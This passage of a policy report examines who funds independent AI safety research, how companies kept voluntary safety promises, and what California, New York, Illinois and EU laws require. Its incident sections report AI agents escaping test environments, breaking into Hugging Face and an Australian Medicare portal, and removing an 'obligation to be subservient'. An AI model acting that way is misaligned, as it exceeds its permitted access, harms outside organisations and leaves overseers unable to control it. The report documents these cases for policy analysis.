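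| Who runs it | Meridian Institute until 2025, then the Frontier Model Forum | UK AI Security Institute | Schmidt Sciences |
| Notable condition | First round covered released models only | Monthly payment, after progress reports | No lobbying or policy advocacy |

Schmidt Sciences, which supports all three, is the philanthropy of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. Their gifts therefore also come from industry money, although the funds list them as philanthropy.

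### The AI Safety Fund

The four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum announced this fund together. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the companies saw it as an important part of keeping a promise they had made at the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, would run the fund with advice from outside experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies, so the companies had some say from the start.

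Meridian invited researchers to apply for the first round instead of holding an open competition. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, projects could study only deployed models and the results would be public. Limiting projects to deployed models meant that grantees did not have to ask a donor for special access, but it also prevented the fund from paying anyone to study the unreleased models that have since caused some of the most serious incidents.

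In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published that December, lists 11 grantees selected from more than 100 proposals. Together they had received more than $5 million. The call for proposals went out while Meridian was still running the fund, and the announcement doesn't name the reviewers, so it is unclear whether Meridian or the forum made the final choices.

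Judging by their titles, most of the 11 projects test AI systems for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. None appears to examine how a particular developer trains its models or whether it follows its own safety policy. The topics in the call may explain this, but the donors had good commercial reasons to be happy with them.

*The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal for a fund that supports researchers at nonprofits and universities, similarly argues that companies prefer safety research that suits their strengths and neglect areas such as alignment theory and the study of how small models work internally. However, OpenAI's next large grant went to the kind of theory that the appeal describes as neglected. The appeal also competes with the companies' fund for attention, so its criticism may not be impartial.

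The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", according to its *AI Safety Fund* page. The forum will now decide which bottlenecks are urgent.

### OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project in February 2026, about a fifth of the project's total funding. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outsiders should explore ideas that do not fit any one company's plans, and accepts that AI companies have no special advantage in many kinds of useful research. The project pays for work in fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science.

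OpenAI says its money did not influence the choice of projects and only let the fund support more of those that reviewers had already vetted. This is believable because applications closed in September 2025, five months before the grant became public.

The selection process was also more demanding than most. More than 800 teams applied, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) shortlisted 101, and 60 won grants. Institute staff helped shortlisted teams improve their proposals before a separate panel judged them. But *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, published by the institute, also allowed each donor to score applications "according to their own criteria", and it does not specify how much those scores counted. Anthropic and Amazon were already donors when the institute wrote this rule, so OpenAI's assurance does not settle whether any company influenced the results.

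A fund's advisers can also have conflicts of interest. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The guidance gives the board no role in choosing projects, and LawZero may well have deserved its grant. But in such a small field, the people best qualified to advise a fund often want money from it too.

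The fund has not been dependable, even though the government manages it. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

The subject matter also limits the conflict of interest, because a theorem about complexity is very unlikely to embarrass OpenAI, whatever the result. The grant is therefore weak evidence of whether the company would pay for research that could embarrass it.

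### The multi-agent safety call

The third fund is for research on what happens when AI agents with different owners interact. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives the example of an unpredictable flurry of economic activity. Other possible dangers include collusion between agents.

Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation each published a paper that inspired the fund's research agenda, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The donors therefore influenced the questions before anyone applied. They also consider applications jointly, and the donor that pays for a project can add its own terms. One selection criterion is whether companies would be unlikely to solve the problem by themselves, which works against commercial influence.

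Google.org, Google's charitable arm, attaches the most detailed terms, which are set out in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*. Researchers must publish their code under an open licence within three months of writing it, make their data freely available where privacy law allows, and file no patents on the work. Google can therefore use the results freely, but so can everyone else, as one would want from research meant as a public good.

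Google.org also requires projects to comply with Google's AI Principles, which Google writes and can change. Researchers studying Google's own agents might reasonably object to this requirement. They can refuse Google.org's terms and still seek money from Schmidt Sciences, ARIA or the Cooperative AI Foundation, though this leaves them fewer possible funders. More funds should let applicants refuse one funder's terms and still seek money from the others.

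The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* says the ban on lobbying also covers research focused on advocating a specific policy or law. Such rules are common in charitable funding. A team could use its grant to show that shopping agents secretly fix prices, but not to campaign for a law against it. Schmidt Sciences also pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts, and each new gift depends partly on progress.

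### Fortunes in AI shares

These three funds total about $56 million. People and foundations hold AI company shares worth thousands of times as much.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company also matched early employees' donations at three to one, and that about half of its staff take part in donation matching. In October 2026, Anthropic proposed putting another 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. That stake would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation given in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

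The fund would not be independent of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes it as a company that Anthropic would wholly own, and the board could add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time Anthropic's value rose by half. When the plan came out, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

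Independent safety researchers may receive very little of this money. Anthropic intends to keep its safety research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Anthropic's example of what the fund might do is help workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

The OpenAI Foundation has a closer tie to its company. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion according to Olson, and can appoint OpenAI's board. A grantee who reported a serious flaw in OpenAI's models would be criticising a company whose directors the funder chooses. But the foundation could also do more about the flaw than most funders could, because it could press those directors to fix it.

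Dustin Moskovitz's position is harder to classify because his Facebook fortune has paid for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, but he was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

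Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, but he told the newspaper that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." A donor who says this in public is unlikely to punish a grantee for saying it too. But the nonprofit may still hold the shares, in which case its ability to give would depend on Anthropic's success.

In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, later helped METR investigate OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face. An investor in one AI company had therefore helped pay for scrutiny of its main rival. There is no evidence that this influenced the investigation. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that the organisation is "the Anthropic Foundation". The funding connection still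 gives OpenAI an easy way to dismiss criticism it dislikes.

### Forecasts of future giving

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give away about $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually.

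The forecast assumed that both companies would go public, but only Anthropic had done so by late November. It also depends on share prices and on donors keeping their promises reasonably soon. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come through Coefficient, which expects to give about $2 billion across all its causes in 2026.

Much of the money will go to other causes. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) forecasts tens of billions of dollars for effective altruism, a movement whose interests also include bed nets, eye surgery and shrimp welfare. Nobody knows what share independent AI safety research will receive. At 5% of $40 billion, it would get $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient plans to give to AI safety in 2026. At 0.5%, it would get $200 million, less than Coefficient already gives.

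### What happens if AI shares fall

Suppose a foundation has $7 billion in AI shares and $3 billion in cash, and gives away a tenth of its assets each year. If the shares fall by 80%, it loses $5.6 billion, or 56% of its assets, and its annual giving drops from $1 billion to $440 million. If it has already promised $600 million in grants for the coming year, it must break some of those promises or give away more than a tenth of its remaining assets, and new applicants will probably get nothing.

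If only 20% of the foundation's assets were in AI shares, the same crash would reduce its total assets by 16%. The foundation could therefore protect its grantees by selling most of its AI shares early. But it would then have less to give away if the shares kept rising, and donors who made their fortunes from AI may find that hard to accept.

The Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported AI safety as one of its main causes. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

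Large shareholdings also create a conflict of interest. If a grantee's report lowered AI share prices by 5%, the foundation with $7 billion in those shares would lose $350 million, or 70 times the cost of a $5 million grant. Even if its managers sincerely care about safety, they might prefer to fund work that is unlikely to affect share prices, such as mathematics.

If outside scrutiny depends on AI companies' share prices, as Stan argues, a crash could be particularly bad for safety, because developers might cut their own safety teams just as funding for outside research disappeared. But developers would also have less money to build more capable models, so the overall effect on risk is hard to predict.

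### Do donors silence their grantees?

Company money pays for research that might not happen otherwise. The Alignment Project's grants average about £450,000, so OpenAI's £5.6 million covers roughly 12 of its 60 projects. Some of those 12 might have found another donor, but the Alignment Project turned away more than 700 applications, so other funders had plenty of candidates. Berger says that organisations such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is defending his own grants, but no government or customer was offering to pay for such work on that scale when Coefficient began funding it.

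The best-known allegation of pressure by a technology donor comes from outside AI safety. In 2017 the think tank New America parted with a team of monopoly researchers after the team's leader, Barry Lynn, praised a European fine against Google. The New York Times reported that New America had received more than $21 million from Google, Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. Lynn blamed Google's influence for the split, while New America's president blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues. Google said it had not threatened to cut off funding.

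There is no equally clear case among the three AI funds. The closest is METR's admission about its OpenAI report, but the admission concerned access rather than a grant.

Some grantees have criticised their donors. Google helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, and one of the fund's 11 grantees, FAR.AI, exposed Gemini's attempts to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Another grantee, Apollo Research, has warned that AI companies may ignore what outside evaluators tell them.

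These examples show that taking company money does not always silence researchers. But both organisations have several sources of income and good reputations, so they can risk annoying a donor. A young researcher whose whole salary depends on one grant has more to lose. If she drops a project the funder might dislike before writing a proposal, journalists will have no dispute to report, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that there is no pressure.

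### Which safeguards would help?

The most useful protection a company can offer voluntarily is probably to let people with no stake in the company choose both the topics and the projects it funds. The Alignment Project comes closest to this, though it should drop the rule that lets donors score applications. The AI Safety Fund shows how easily this protection can be lost, since the forum took over only because Meridian closed. A fund could avoid this by naming a second independent administrator in advance, but the company would still decide whether to give again.

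Pooling money from several donors makes it harder for any one of them to punish a grantee. If OpenAI left the Alignment Project, about four-fifths of the money would remain. Pooling helps less when the donors have the same interests. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are competitors, but none of them would gain from a study showing that AI companies in general hide unfavourable safety results. A fall in AI share prices could also hurt them all at once.

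Disclosure should cover donors' shareholdings as well as their names. If the public doesn't know which nonprofit holds the Moskovitz shares, its grantees may not know they have a conflict to declare. Even fuller disclosure wouldn't stop researchers from keeping quiet to protect their funding.

Multi-year grants would help her more, because she could publish an unwelcome result without losing next month's salary. But the pressure would return as renewal approached, and the grant would still depend on the donor's finances. In the example of the foundation with $10 billion, a crash would threaten even grants it had already agreed to. Donors could protect the grants by putting the full amount in a separate account at the start, but that would make it harder to stop paying a team that did poor work. The Alignment Project instead normally pays for each month's work only after it is done.

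Some researchers, including METR, refuse all payment from AI companies, but METR still relies on the companies for free credits and internal access. Refusing industry-derived money will also mean giving up more funding as more philanthropic money comes from AI shares. Few nonprofits could survive rejecting all of it, because they would have to reject Coefficient's grants.

A compulsory levy would remove companies' choice about whether to give, so they could not withdraw the money after a critical report. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, more than the three funds' combined total, and revenue may fall less than share prices in a crash. But a levy needs a law, and companies would lobby over its size and who controls it. An independent board could choose the projects, though its members would have to come from the same small field as the applicants.

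## How companies have kept voluntary promises, and the dispute over binding rules

Governments began by asking frontier developers for promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. If companies keep such promises without being forced to, the case for binding rules is weaker.

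### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on how well they could show that they had kept their commitments. The eight commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and labelling sound and images made by AI. The researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

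The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The scoring counted a lack of public disclosure as failure, which makes some of the low scores hard to interpret. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies, some of which hardly build models at all, scored zero. But only one of the eight commitments promised any public reporting, and a company that protects its weights well has good reason not to describe its security measures.

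Other scores were too generous. Eight companies got the full four points, out of a total of 30, for labelling AI-made sound and images because they don't make any. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% therefore measures how much companies could show they had done, and the share of promises they kept could be higher or lower.

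All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, or that their red teaming covered every danger on the White House's list. Wang and colleagues also note that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments, so it is unclear whether companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

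### Two broader scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices, including some they never promised to adopt. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores only what companies disclose.

| | White House study | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | August 2025 | July 2026 | December 2025 |
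| Companies | 16 | 9 | 13 |
| Criteria | 30 questions drawn from the promises | 37 indicators in six areas | 100 indicators |
| Who scores | University researchers | Seven experts chosen by the institute | University researchers |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, C+ | IBM, 95 out of 100 |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Mistral, F | xAI and Midjourney, 14 out of 100 |
| Does silence count as failure? | Yes | Often, at the reviewers' discretion | Yes, by design |

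In the AI Safety Index, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Every company did badly on "existential safety", meaning preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades but kept the individual ones secret, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or some gave an A and others an F. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

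The Future of Life Institute campaigns for regulation, and its president, Max Tegmark, has complained that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants", according to The American Bazaar. The institute's index partly rewards companies for agreeing with it. They get credit for answering its survey, for supporting safety laws, and for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. These indicators are a small part of the total score, but a company that opposes the institute's policies will lose marks however carefully it tests its models.

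The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all promised in some form to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers, have since weakened or dropped that promise. Some made it conditional on what competitors do. This finding doesn't depend on the index's grades, since anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the changes as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. The companies changed their policies openly rather than secretly breaking their promises, but a promise offers little protection if a company can rewrite it when it becomes expensive to keep.

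The fall in the Transparency Index's average score, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, is less reliable evidence. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team had made several indicators harder to satisfy. The team also had to gather the information for six of the 13 companies itself in 2025, whereas every company submitted its own report in 2024, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence of declining transparency. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

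The rankings also conflict. OpenAI led the White House study but came second from last among the six companies that the Transparency Index has covered every year. IBM had the highest transparency score ever recorded but an average score in the White House study. Citing a single scorecard as proof that a company is responsible or irresponsible is therefore selective. The two university studies are also not fully independent, since Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished scoring.

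### What companies disclosed in 2026

The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Companies have since published much more about what goes wrong inside them.

On September 16 OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how it will track, investigate and disclose cases of unintended model behavior. It also disclosed six cases from the previous six months. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Fortune counted 19 published cases by mid-October, most from May or June.

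Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its report, says the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they ignored evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

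These reports are useful, and no scorecard could have predicted them. But outsiders don't know how many cases the companies left out. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the two counts use similar definitions, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of its cases.

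### The Medicare breach

Documents from the Australian parliament show in unusual detail how slowly news of an incident can spread. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

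OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10 it emailed an address that the Medicare agency uses for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

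Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, then at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and the government took another nine to inform its own leaders. A law requiring companies to report incidents within a few days of discovering them would have removed most of the 29 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54.

Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

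### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped their test environment.

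Bonta brought the case without an AI-specific law, relying on California's Unfair Competition Law and the older doctrine of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large. He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices at issue, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He is also asking for $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more.

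The complaint also says that Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September. He says the company responded with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations. Pusateri has a point about incentives. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's failures comes from OpenAI, and a rival that published nothing would be harder to sue. Requiring every developer to disclose would make openness less of a disadvantage.

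### From this record to binding rules

Supporters of binding rules draw three conclusions from this record. Outsiders usually cannot check a promise unless the company publishes the evidence. Companies weaken promises when keeping them would put them at a competitive disadvantage, as all four did with their pledges to pause. And people affected by a serious incident may not hear about it until months later. They argue that a law could give every developer the same duties and penalize violations, so that a careful company would not fall behind by keeping its word. This would address the market failures that make companies underspend on safety.

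The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds a historical argument. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes led the work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Bommasani, who co-wrote both university scorecards, was one of the lead writers. The report recommends more transparency, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and an incident reporting system, but it does not endorse any particular bill.

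The report makes three main historical comparisons:

- The early internet's designers made choices that became very hard to change once millions of people depended on them, and security suffered. Early decisions about AI may last just as long.
- Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful and told the public otherwise. The report concludes that governments should not rely on an industry's account of its own product.
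- Oil companies' scientists forecast global warming decades ago while the companies cast doubt on it in public. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, found that 63% to 83% of the company's internal forecasts proved accurate.

The tobacco and oil cases strongly support disclosure and outside checks, because the companies had the crucial knowledge and nobody could make them share it. The cases are weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is, because a search for industries that hid real harms leaves out fears that proved exaggerated. In the 1970s, for example, biologists halted some experiments on combining DNA from different species because they feared a catastrophe, and regulators later relaxed the rules when the danger proved much smaller than expected. AI companies have also volunteered more bad news about their products than tobacco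 companies did.

Companies' broken and weakened promises do not show that laws would work better. Wang and colleagues note that researchers still have little evidence comparing voluntary and compulsory approaches to AI. In the Transparency Index, companies that signed the European Union's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that did not, but the signers may already have been more open.

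### Is there enough evidence to regulate well?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, which would give society time to adapt. They also argue that restricting powerful models to a few approved companies could do harm by concentrating power and might never bring any benefit.

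*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives the main reply, which is that companies hold much of the evidence, so a government that waits for proof rewards them for not looking for it or not disclosing it. The paper recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document risks and report incidents. The California report adds that evidence of danger doesn't require people to have died already, just as it's possible to predict what a nuclear weapon would do to a city without seeing one explode over it.

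The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect more information about AI's failures. Their objection is strong against licences and bans that assume a particular catastrophe, but it hardly applies to reporting duties, which are most valuable when little is known. The 2026 incidents also weakened the objection in the case of hacking, because attacks on real organisations are now documented. The incidents settled much less about the risk of extinction.

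### Do compliance costs favor large firms?

The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz argue in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that large companies can absorb the cost of regulation while start-ups cannot. Their firm invests in AI start-ups, so they have money at stake, but a fixed cost does take a larger share of a small company's budget.

The best-known estimates of compliance costs concern the European Union's AI Act. In a study for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) listed the tasks the draft law would require, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied those hours by wages. They estimated that for a high-risk AI product costing €170,000 to develop, such as software that screens job applicants, compliance would cost about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost. A company with no quality management system would have to spend another €193,000 to €330,000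 to set one up.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, extrapolated from these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) to predict that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers behind the original study objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk products, a small minority, and to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. All of these numbers were estimates made before the law existed.

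*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined how Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, affected more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, including Google and Facebook, so market concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of this effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area that regulators watched most closely.

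The cost objection therefore holds against rules that apply equally to every company. Suppose a law required the moderate kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would cost Anthropic less than 0.002% of its annual revenue at the recent rate, but it would cost a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue 10%. Exempting companies below a certain revenue solves most of the problem. But an exempt company could still release a dangerous model, so a law might need a second test based on what the model can do.

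### Can rules keep up with the technology?

In *The Pacing Problem and the Future of Technology Regulation* (2018), Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, describes a "pacing problem" in which technology changes faster than law and the gap keeps growing. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, for example, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations.

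Limits based on computing power may become outdated especially quickly. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because smaller models are improving and developers find ways to improve models after training. A fixed threshold can exclude small models that are dangerous and include large ones that are harmless.

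A legislature can avoid much of this by writing duties that leave out technical details. A rule that companies must promptly tell an organisation when their agents have broken into its computers would have covered the Medicare breach and should still make sense in ten years. Lawmakers can also let a regulator update the technical limits, which is faster than passing a new law but gives officials more discretion. Voluntary policies adapt more quickly, but the retreat from promises to pause shows that companies can use this flexibility to lower their standards as well as to improve them.

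### The burden of differing state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state AI laws, arguing that hundreds of pending bills could slow American companies down. A company with customers nationwide may have to follow every state's rules, and handling 50 sets of definitions and forms would waste effort.

These numbers also come from privacy law. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund, estimated in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022) that state laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. It extrapolated from the cost of existing privacy rules and assumed every state would pass its own law. The Center for Data Innovation, which produced the €31 billion estimate for Europe, is affiliated with the foundation.

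This figure has little bearing on frontier AI. Privacy laws affect a huge number of ordinary businesses, while the state laws on AI catastrophes cover a handful of developers. Most pending bills never pass, and many deal with other subjects, such as faked images in elections. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for frontier developers are fairly similar. A developer facing two reporting deadlines can meet both by meeting the shorter one. The laws could still conflict if one state required developers to publish something that another required them to keep secret.

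At most, this argument supports replacing many state laws with one national law, not having no law at all. If Congress overrode the state laws without passing its own rules, developers would have somewhat less paperwork, but the public would have only the companies' voluntary promises to rely on.

### Can the industry capture its regulators?

Regulatory capture is the only one of these objections that applies to every kind of rule, since an industry can try to bend any of them. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where many farmers owned them and where trucks posed less of a competitive threat to railways. The pattern fits his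 theory, but it is only a correlation, and the limits also depended on road quality.

Andreessen applied the argument to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He warned that some companies encourage fear of AI because they would profit from rules that keep competitors out.

Later studies of individual officials reach mixed results. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners who left for private law firms had granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, tracked 336 lawyers at the American stock market regulator and found that those with private careers ahead of them mostly pursued cases more aggressively, apparently to show their skill. The hope of an industry job can make an official more lenient or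 stricter. The risk of leniency is worth taking seriously in AI, where companies pay far more than governments and few people have the skills.

Evidence about AI itself is still mostly opinion. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 policy experts about how the industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 lobbying and 10 influence over academic research. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to weak rules, the wrong priorities or no rules at all, which is almost the opposite of Andreessen's concern. An industry strong enough to capture a regulator could also stop a legislature from creating one, so leaving AI unregulated does not avoid the problem.

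Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars often diagnose capture on weak evidence, and that capture comes in degrees and can be limited. How much companies could gain from capture depends partly on how a rule is designed. A licensing office makes a decision worth billions each time a company wants to release a model, and established companies could use the office to delay a rival. A law that requires every large developer to publish its incidents gives officials far fewer favours to hand out, although companies would still lobby over what counts as an incident.

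## What existing and proposed laws do for outside scrutiny

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's has been in force since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act also covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with it. These laws mostly require developers to publish information or report it to officials. The table shows what the laws give to people outside the companies.

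| Law | Who inspects | Who appoints and pays them | What they may see | What the public sees | Whistleblower protection | Research funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody; officials read developers' reports | The state | What developers send them | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, yearly incident totals | For safety staff | A plan for public computing, if the state pays for it |
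| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody; officials read developers' reports | The state, which bills developers for the cost | What developers send them | The same | None in the act | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | The developer | Evidence of compliance | Developers' safety practices | For employees | None mentioned in law firms' summaries |
| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office or its experts; outside evaluators under the code | The AI Office for its experts; the developer for evaluators | The model, and source code if the AI Office asks | Summaries, where needed to reduce serious risks | For employees and contractors | None in the rules on models |

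### Which companies the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Anyone who trains one has some duties, but the heavier ones apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds, and Illinois follows both states closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

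The revenue test spares start-ups most of the cost of compliance, but it leaves a gap in enforcement. A start-up that trained a frontier model would have to report a serious incident in California or New York, yet the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

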